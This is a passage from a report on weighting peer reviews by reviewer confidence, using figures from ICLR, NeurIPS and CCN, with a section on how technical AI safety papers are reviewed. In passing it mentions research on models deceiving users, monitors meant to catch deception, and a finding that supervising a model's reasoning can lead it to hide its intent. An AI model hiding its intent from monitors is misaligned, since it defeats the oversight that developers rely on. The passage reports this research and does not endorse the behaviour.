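The conference can remove this problem by centring the ratings, which means subtracting the average rating at each confidence level before taking the weighted average. Both papers in the example then score 0, whatever the weights. Dividing each centred rating by the standard deviation at its confidence level would also correct for less confident reviewers keeping their ratings near the average.

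However, centring is only appropriate if the gap comes from how reviewers use the scale. If weak papers are easier to judge, they will get more of the confident reviews, and subtracting the group average will make them look better than they are. Estimating the gap only between reviewers of the same paper would avoid this.

A harder problem arises if finding a flaw makes a reviewer more confident. The reviewer who spots a broken proof then reports a confidence of 5, while the two who missed it report a 3. The ratings differ because the first reviewer is right, and centring would raise the rating that most deserves attention. An area chair can tell which case applies by reading the reviews, but not by applying a formula to the scores.

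### Incentives to overstate confidence

Reviewers have little reason to misreport their confidence while it has no definite effect, but weighting reviews by confidence would give them one. Suppose two reviewers with a confidence of 3 both rate a paper 6, and a third, who wants to reject it, rates it 3. If the third reviewer honestly reports a confidence of 3, the paper's weighted average is 5. If they report a 5 instead, the average drops to (5 × 3 + 3 × 6 + 3 × 6)/11 = 4.64. To get the same result under a plain average, they would have to lower their rating from 3 to about 1.9. An unusually low rating needs some justification in the text of the review, but nobody can check a confidence score.

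Reviewers who dislike a line of research or want to help a friend have more to gain than those competing for places, so competition is probably not the main motive. Many reviewers have papers of their own at the conference, but ICLR accepts thousands of papers, so getting one rejected barely improves anyone else's chances. NeurIPS warns that a small number of reviewers have bid deceptively to influence which papers they get, and it bans secret cooperation between authors and reviewers. A reviewer who does either is unlikely to report a confidence of only 3.

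Overstated confidence does more damage than ordinary noise because it gives extra weight to the least trustworthy ratings. Roos and colleagues' model treats strategic rating as part of a random error that is the same size for everyone. That assumption is reasonable for a plain average, but under confidence weighting the strategic ratings would count most.

If every reviewer eventually reported a confidence of 5, the weights would be equal again, and area chairs would lose any information the score had given them. Before then, influence would shift from modest reviewers to bold ones, favouring senior researchers and reviews written by language models.

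A conference could compare each confidence score with the same reviewer's average, so that someone who always reports a 5 gets no extra weight. But reviewers could still report low confidence on papers they don't care about in order to gain influence on one they do, and most of them review too few papers to have a stable average.

### Weighting combined with rating-scale calibration

MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2017) combined confidence weights with a correction for harsh and generous assessors in *Calibration with Confidence*, which Arbuzov and colleagues cite as related work. In its simplest form, such a method gives every paper a value v and every reviewer an offset b, and chooses them to make the sum of

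c × (rating − v − b)²

over all reviews as small as possible, where c is the weight for the reviewer's confidence. One can solve this by going back and forth. Given the offsets, each paper's value is the weighted average of its corrected ratings. Given the values, each reviewer's offset is the weighted average amount by which their ratings exceed them. Confidence then affects both the paper's score and the estimate of how harsh a reviewer is, so a rating that the reviewer called a guess counts for less in both.

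The correction needs reviewers who assess many papers. In the 2014 NeurIPS data, the offset had a variance of 0.24, and a reviewer's opinion of one paper had a variance of 1.27. An offset estimated from m papers therefore has an error variance of at least 1.27/m, so subtracting it removes more noise than it adds only if m is at least 6. The real minimum is higher because the values of the papers are also uncertain. KDD's reviewers had about eight papers each, which may be just enough. With fewer papers, the conference should subtract only part of the estimated offset.

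Combining the two methods deals with one kind of unfairness, because a harsh reviewer who is always confident no longer lowers the score of every paper they review. But the combined method still needs the right values of c, and using the raw scores from 1 to 5 would mean treating a reviewer at level 5 as five times as precise as one at level 1. Reviewers would also still have an incentive to overstate their confidence.

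### Weights from past reviews

Reviews could be weighted by reviewers' past reviews instead of their self-reported confidence. Zahorodnii and colleagues tested this on the 2023 Conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience (CCN), where 589 authors reviewed 527 abstracts. Each abstract received about nine reviews, and each reviewer rated about eight abstracts. Agreement among reviewers was very low, at 0.16.

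The study used the average impact score from all of an abstract's reviewers as the standard of accuracy. It weighted each reviewer by the inverse of their mean squared deviation from the average scores on other abstracts, excluding the one being predicted. It then used a subset of each abstract's reviews to predict its overall average. The predictions had a mean squared deviation of 0.055 with a plain average of the subset and 0.046 with a weighted average, which is 16% lower.

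That is a much larger gain than the 0.7% in the KDD example. If there were two equally common types of reviewer, one would have to be about 2.4 times as precise as the other to produce a 16% reduction. Reviewers therefore seem to differ more in precision than their self-rated expertise suggests, at least when precision is measured by agreement with the other reviewers.

Zahorodnii and colleagues found no correlation between how well reviewers' own abstracts scored and how close their reviews came to the average (r = −0.02). Weighting reviews by the reviewer's scores as an author left the deviation unchanged at 0.055. These results are another reason to doubt that giving prominent researchers more say would make decisions more accurate.

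Weighting reviews by reviewers' past records would probably work less well at a large machine learning conference. An ICLR paper has about four reviews, so the average of the other three is a much noisier standard than CCN's. ICLR's public data also have no identifier that links one person's reviews, so Zahorodnii and colleagues couldn't repeat the test there. Even with linked reviews, an estimate of a reviewer's error variance is typically off by about half when it is based on eight reviews, and by about 70% when it is based on four. In a simulation by Zahorodnii and colleagues, the weights still beat the plain average with only five past reviews per person, but they assumed that the true quality of the earlier papers was known almost exactly.

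Conferences could keep longer records on reviewers. ACL Rolling Review expects OpenReview to add a persistent history for each reviewer, perhaps with some information shared between venues. ICML already asks area chairs to rate its reviewers. Using those ratings would avoid judging reviewers by agreement alone, although the NeurIPS 2022 experiment suggests the ratings might favour long reviews.

Weighting reviews by each reviewer's past record removes the incentive to overstate confidence but creates an incentive to conform. A reviewer who wants a good record has a reason to rate papers as they expect others to, and someone who regularly finds errors that everyone else misses would end up with a low weight. Checking past reviews against verified errors or later reproductions would be fairer, but no conference has enough of these for each reviewer.

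Confidence scores could still add information to a reviewer's past record. The record shows how precise a reviewer usually is, while a confidence score can help distinguish the papers they understood from the ones they didn't. If a reviewer with a good record reports a 2 instead of their usual 4, that change may be more informative than a difference in confidence between two reviewers. Judging by CCN's data, a conference that keeps reviewer identities and records confidence could probably test this.

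### Using confidence to add reviewers

Confidence scores may be more useful for deciding which papers need another review than for weighting reviews. NIPS 2016 used them this way, flagging papers whose reviews had too little confidence. With the ICLR 2025 noise figures, the average score from three less confident reviewers correlates with quality at 0.61, compared with 0.66 for three confident reviewers. Adding one confident reviewer to the three less confident ones raises the correlation to 0.68.

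If reviewers choose their confidence levels independently, only about 6% of papers with three reviewers would have nobody at level 4 or 5, so giving each of these papers one more review would increase the total number of reviews by 2%. The extra review would also help these papers somewhat more than others. Adding a confident reviewer raises the correlation by 0.07 when the first three reviewers are less confident, compared with 0.05 when they are already confident. A conference with few reviewers to spare would therefore do best to look for papers that are both near the acceptance threshold and short of confident reviews.

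Reviewers would also have less reason to overstate their confidence, because a high confidence score would no longer give their rating more weight. A reviewer could still report a 4 to avoid another opinion, but honestly reporting a 2 would bring in someone who knows the subject better.

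## Confidence weighting for technical AI safety papers

Nobody appears to have tested confidence weighting on technical AI safety papers. The conclusions below are therefore inferred from studies of machine learning papers in general and from calculations with ICLR's figures. They suggest that weighting would help safety papers even less than other papers if the specialists who review them tend to make the same mistakes as one another, and would help more if reviewers from outside the field are very poor judges of safety work.

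### What counts as a safety paper

Technical AI safety researchers look for ways to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some papers propose methods for training or monitoring models. Others test whether a model deceives its users, study how it works internally, or try to prove that a safeguard works. Researchers disagree about which work belongs to the field, partly because they mean different things by "alignment", the usual word for making AI systems behave as they should.

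*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of alignment. An aligned system may be one that reliably does what its developers intend, one that doesn't worsen harmful social trends, or one that doesn't pursue goals that could lead it to take control from people. These aims can conflict. A model that makes fewer false statements is more reliable and spreads less misinformation, but researchers worried about a takeover may object that the same improvement makes a misaligned model better at scheming.

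Two alignment experts could both report a confidence of 5 and still disagree about whether a result is progress, because they disagree about what the research is for. Weighting their ratings by confidence can't settle that disagreement.

Many safety papers compete with other machine learning papers in the main conference tracks. ICLR groups alignment and safety with fairness and privacy in one area, as the labels in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) show. NeurIPS 2025 put safety under the social and economic aspects of machine learning, according to the list in *InnoEval* (2026). Safety work can do well in the main tracks, and ICLR named a paper on safety alignment among its outstanding papers of 2025. AAAI, another large conference, offered safety papers their own track at its 2026 meeting through its *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment*.

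Safety papers can also go to workshops. ICLR accepted 40 workshops for 2025, including one on alignment between humans and AI. A dedicated journal is also planned. Its managing editors, MacKinlay and Riedel, say in *an alignment journal coming soon* that it will start with conceptual and theoretical work, such as safety proofs and the theory of agents. They argue that existing venues lack suitable reviewers for some of this work. They have an interest in saying so, but if they are right, reviewers of such papers should often report low confidence.

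### Acceptance rates and ratings by topic

NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives an acceptance rate of 24.5% for the main track, and ICLR (2026) accepted 27.4% of its valid submissions, but neither figure is specific to safety papers. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* includes 24 papers from ICLR's alignment and safety area, 62% of which were accepted. Half of its 12 interpretability papers were also accepted, so its sample probably contains a much larger share of accepted papers than the conference does.

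*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on differences between topics. It sorts 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 into topics by their titles and abstracts. Among the 146 topics with enough papers, acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a technique for building three-dimensional scenes from images.

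Acceptance rates also varied by topic among papers with similar ratings. Among papers with an average rating near 5, ICLR accepted 52.6% in the five most successful topics and 6.6% in the five least successful. Those are the extremes of 55 topics, so chance exaggerates the gap. In 2026, the median difference between two topics at that rating was about 6 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues warn that these differences don't show that papers with equal ratings are equally good, or that every difference between topics is unjustified. Reviewers in one field may be more generous, and area chairs may know this and correct for it. Area chairs may also know things about a paper that aren't reflected in its ratings.

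Among the topics for which Xu and colleagues give yearly figures, hallucination mitigation, which tries to stop models from making things up, is the closest to safety. ICLR accepted 41.0% of 39 such papers in 2025 and 28.7% of 108 in 2026, when its average acceptance rate by the same count was 28.5%. Whether hallucination mitigation is a safety topic depends on the meaning of alignment. Papers with a societal and fairness label, used only in 2024, had one of the lowest acceptance rates, but Xu and colleagues caution that the label's definition may have been ambiguous.

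Reviewers' confidence doesn't explain the differences in acceptance between topics. Topic predicted decisions just as well after Xu and colleagues added reviewers' average confidence, its spread and several other signals to their model. They also found no significant correlation between a topic's average confidence and the rating its papers needed for an even chance of acceptance (r = −0.10). Judging by their significance level, though, they compared only about 25 topics, so the correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.4.

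Confidence weighting wouldn't make a safety paper's rating comparable with a computer vision paper's. It could even add a distortion, because average confidence differs between topics and confident reviewers tend to give lower ratings.

### When specialists make the same mistakes

The best weights calculated earlier assume that reviewers' errors are independent, but specialists in a small field may make some of the same errors. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Roytburg and Miller, which found that the AI safety and AI ethics communities each tend to cite their own work. This is evidence that the communities are separate, but not that their members make the same errors.

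Suppose two confident specialists and one less confident outsider review a safety paper. Arbuzov and colleagues' figures for ICLR 2025 give each specialist an error variance of 3.93 and the outsider 5.10, on a scale where quality has a variance of 1. Let ρ be the correlation between the specialists' errors, and assume that the outsider's error is independent of both. If each specialist gets weight w, the error variance of the weighted average is

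2w² × 3.93 × (1 + ρ) + (1 − 2w)² × 5.10.

This is smallest when w × 3.93 × (1 + ρ) equals the outsider's weight times 5.10. The correlation has the same effect on the weights as multiplying each specialist's error variance by 1 + ρ. All three reviewers should count equally when 1 + ρ = 5.10/3.93, or ρ = 0.30. Above that, the outsider should get more weight than either specialist.

| Correlation of the specialists' errors | Best weight for each specialist | Best weight for the outsider | Implied agreement between the specialists |
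|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

Nobody has measured this correlation for safety reviewers, so 0.5 is only an assumption. If it were right, weighting reviewers as if their errors were independent would give an average with 3% more error variance than a plain average.

The last column suggests that such a high correlation is unlikely. If specialists share errors as well as an impression of the paper's merit, their agreement should be high, at (1 + 3.93ρ)/4.93. Agreement among confident reviewers at ICLR 2025 was only 0.20, and safety specialists would have to agree about twice as much for the outsider to deserve the most weight.

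Researchers could check this now with Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics*, which lists each paper's area, rating and confidence. After someone leaked reviewers' identities, ICLR reset the ratings to what they were before authors replied, so they should also be free of discussion effects. A few hundred safety papers with two confident reviewers each would be enough to distinguish an agreement of 0.44 from one of 0.20. A result near 0.20 would make the reversal very unlikely, but one near 0.44 would be harder to interpret because safety papers might vary more in merit.

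The same data probably couldn't show whether confident reviewers of safety papers are more precise than the others. Across all of ICLR 2025, the two groups' agreement differed by only 0.04. Detecting a gap that small takes roughly 5,000 papers, but ICLR's 21 areas averaged only about 900 papers each in 2026.

A much smaller correlation is enough to affect who should review a paper. Suppose an area chair has two specialists and can add one more reviewer. If the errors of any two specialists have correlation ρ, the plain average has an error variance of 3.93(1 + 2ρ)/3 with a third specialist and (7.86(1 + ρ) + 5.10)/9 with the outsider. The outsider is the better choice once ρ exceeds about 0.07. At ρ = 0.5, the error variance is 2.62 with a third specialist and 1.88 with the outsider.

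AI-written reviews may be an example of a weaker source that still adds information. They predicted ICLR 2026's decisions less well than human reviews did, but *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that all reviews together predicted the decisions best, although area chairs had read the reviews before deciding.

### How bad are the outsiders?

These calculations assume that outsiders judge safety papers about as well as less confident reviewers judge ICLR papers in general, but they may do worse. The Alignment journal's managing editors complain that machine learning conferences overemphasize short-term capabilities, and a reviewer who expects a better benchmark score may not know how to judge a safety proof. If the outsider's error variance were three times a specialist's, a plain average would have 30% more error variance than the best weighted average when errors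 are independent, and 11% more at ρ = 0.5. Confidence weighting would then be worth considering if such outsiders reported low confidence.

Jha and colleagues quote well-known researchers who call concerns about an AI takeover "nonsense" or "ridiculously overblown". A reviewer from outside the field who holds that view could confidently mark down every paper motivated by those concerns. Like-minded outsiders would make similar errors, and weighting by confidence would give those errors more weight.

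Jha and colleagues recommend that conferences build a separate reviewer pool for each kind of alignment research. This should produce better-informed reviews, but it would also make the pools smaller and their members more alike. A reasonable compromise is a panel of specialists plus one reviewer from a neighbouring field, such as statistics or computer security, who can check the methods.

### How unevenly reviewers notice harm

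The two-committee experiment at NeurIPS 2021 also shows how consistently reviewers flag potential harm, because the review form asked whether a paper needed an ethics review. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that one committee flagged 23 of the 882 papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22/882), so the committees agreed more than chance would explain. Still, when one committee flagged a paper, the other flagged it too only about 13% of the time.

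If every flag was justified and the committees noticed problems independently, each committee flagged only about 13% of the papers that deserved a flag. If many flags were unnecessary, the committees may have missed fewer of these papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers to flag.

Flagged papers and safety papers only partly overlap. The form's categories included privacy, discrimination, legal compliance and plagiarism. Reviewers should flag a dataset of faces collected without consent, though it isn't safety research. They would have no reason to flag a safety paper that proves something about a method for supervising AI. The most common concern at ICLR 2025 was the legality of data, with 38 cases, but CSPaper's *ICLR 2025 Townhall* also lists attack methods published without a way to counter them, and safety researchers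 do publish attacks.

The result is therefore only indirectly relevant to safety papers. It suggests that reviewers can easily miss a potential harm when they aren't sure what to look for. Beygelzimer and colleagues don't break the flags down by confidence, so it is unknown whether confident reviewers notice more potential harms.

### False reassurance and missed warnings

When a paper makes a reassuring claim, such as that a monitor catches nearly every attempt by a model to deceive its users, wrongly accepting the paper is probably a worse mistake than wrongly rejecting it. If the claim is false and a conference accepts the paper, developers may rely on the monitor and drop other safeguards. If the claim is true and the conference rejects the paper, the method may take longer to spread, but the authors can still post the paper online and may well publish it elsewhere, as happened with many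 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014.

Wrongly rejecting a warning is worse than wrongly accepting one. If a paper shows that a popular safeguard fails, rejecting it leaves people relying on that safeguard for longer, while accepting a false warning mostly wastes effort on unnecessary checks. For example, Jha and colleagues cite 2025 research by Baker and colleagues, which warns that training a model to write acceptable-looking reasoning can lead it to hide its intent. Rejecting a sound result of that kind could be harmful.

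Let p be the probability that a claim is sound, F the cost of accepting it if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is sound. Accepting has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)F is less than pR, or

p > F / (F + R).

If accepting a false claim is as bad as rejecting a sound one, the claim only has to be more likely sound than not. If accepting a false claim is four times as bad, the probability that the claim is sound has to exceed 0.8, and if rejecting a sound one is four times as bad, it only has to exceed 0.2. How bad each mistake is determines how sure an area chair should be before accepting a paper, but it is no reason to change the reviewers' weights, because it doesn't affect their accuracy.

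A stricter standard for all papers would keep out some false claims, but it would also reject more good papers. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated ICLR 2027 with 32% of papers accepted, about 13% of all submissions were accepted without being in the top 32% by quality, and another 13% were in the top 32% but rejected. If ratings and quality follow bell curves with the simulated correlation of 0.60, accepting half as many papers would reduce the first group to about 5% of submissions but raise the second to about 21%. Quality in this simulation is whatever reviewers agree on, so a false claim that convinces everyone would still get through.

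### Other uses of the score

Confidence weighting is especially unsuitable when one reviewer reports a specific flaw. Suppose two reviewers with a confidence of 5 rate a safety paper 8, and a third with a confidence of 2 rates it 3 because a step in the main proof seems to fail. Weighting by confidence raises the average rating from 6.3 to 7.2. But if the step does fail, the paper's main claim is unsupported, however confident the other two reviewers are, and if it holds, the low rating is no longer justified.

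The area chair should therefore have someone check the step before considering any average. The fatal-flaw rule in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment followed a similar principle. Checking a reported flaw takes far less work than reviewing the whole paper again and doesn't depend on whether confidence scores are accurate, but it can't help with flaws that nobody reports.

An area chair can find out where such flaws might remain by asking reviewers which parts they checked, as ICML's 2025 form did. In a safety paper, one of the most important parts is the inference from the experiment to the claim. Jha and colleagues want authors to distinguish the kind of alignment they ultimately hope for from the proxy they measure. An experiment may show that today's models express better preferences without showing that a more capable model would be safe. A reviewer could verify every number in the paper and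 report a confidence of 5 without ever questioning that inference.

If nobody has checked an important part, the area chair can look for another expert. The usual reason is low confidence, but in a small field, three confident reviews from people who work closely together may also call for an outside opinion. Arbuzov and colleagues' working estimate is that an extra review takes about three hours, so a conference could realistically add one for safety papers that are near the acceptance threshold or make claims that developers might rely on.

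The Alignment journal's editors plan to recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields, normally invite at most one reviewer whom the authors suggested, and pay most reviewers $500 to $2,000 per paper. A reviewer of each accepted paper would also write a public summary of its strengths and caveats, which would give readers much more information than a confidence score. Reviewers would receive an AI-written report on the paper, but only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't influence their first assessment. The editors tried paid reviews and summaries on the proceedings of the 2025 ODYSSEY conference, at a cost of about $850 per paper, but haven't reported whether the reviews were more accurate.
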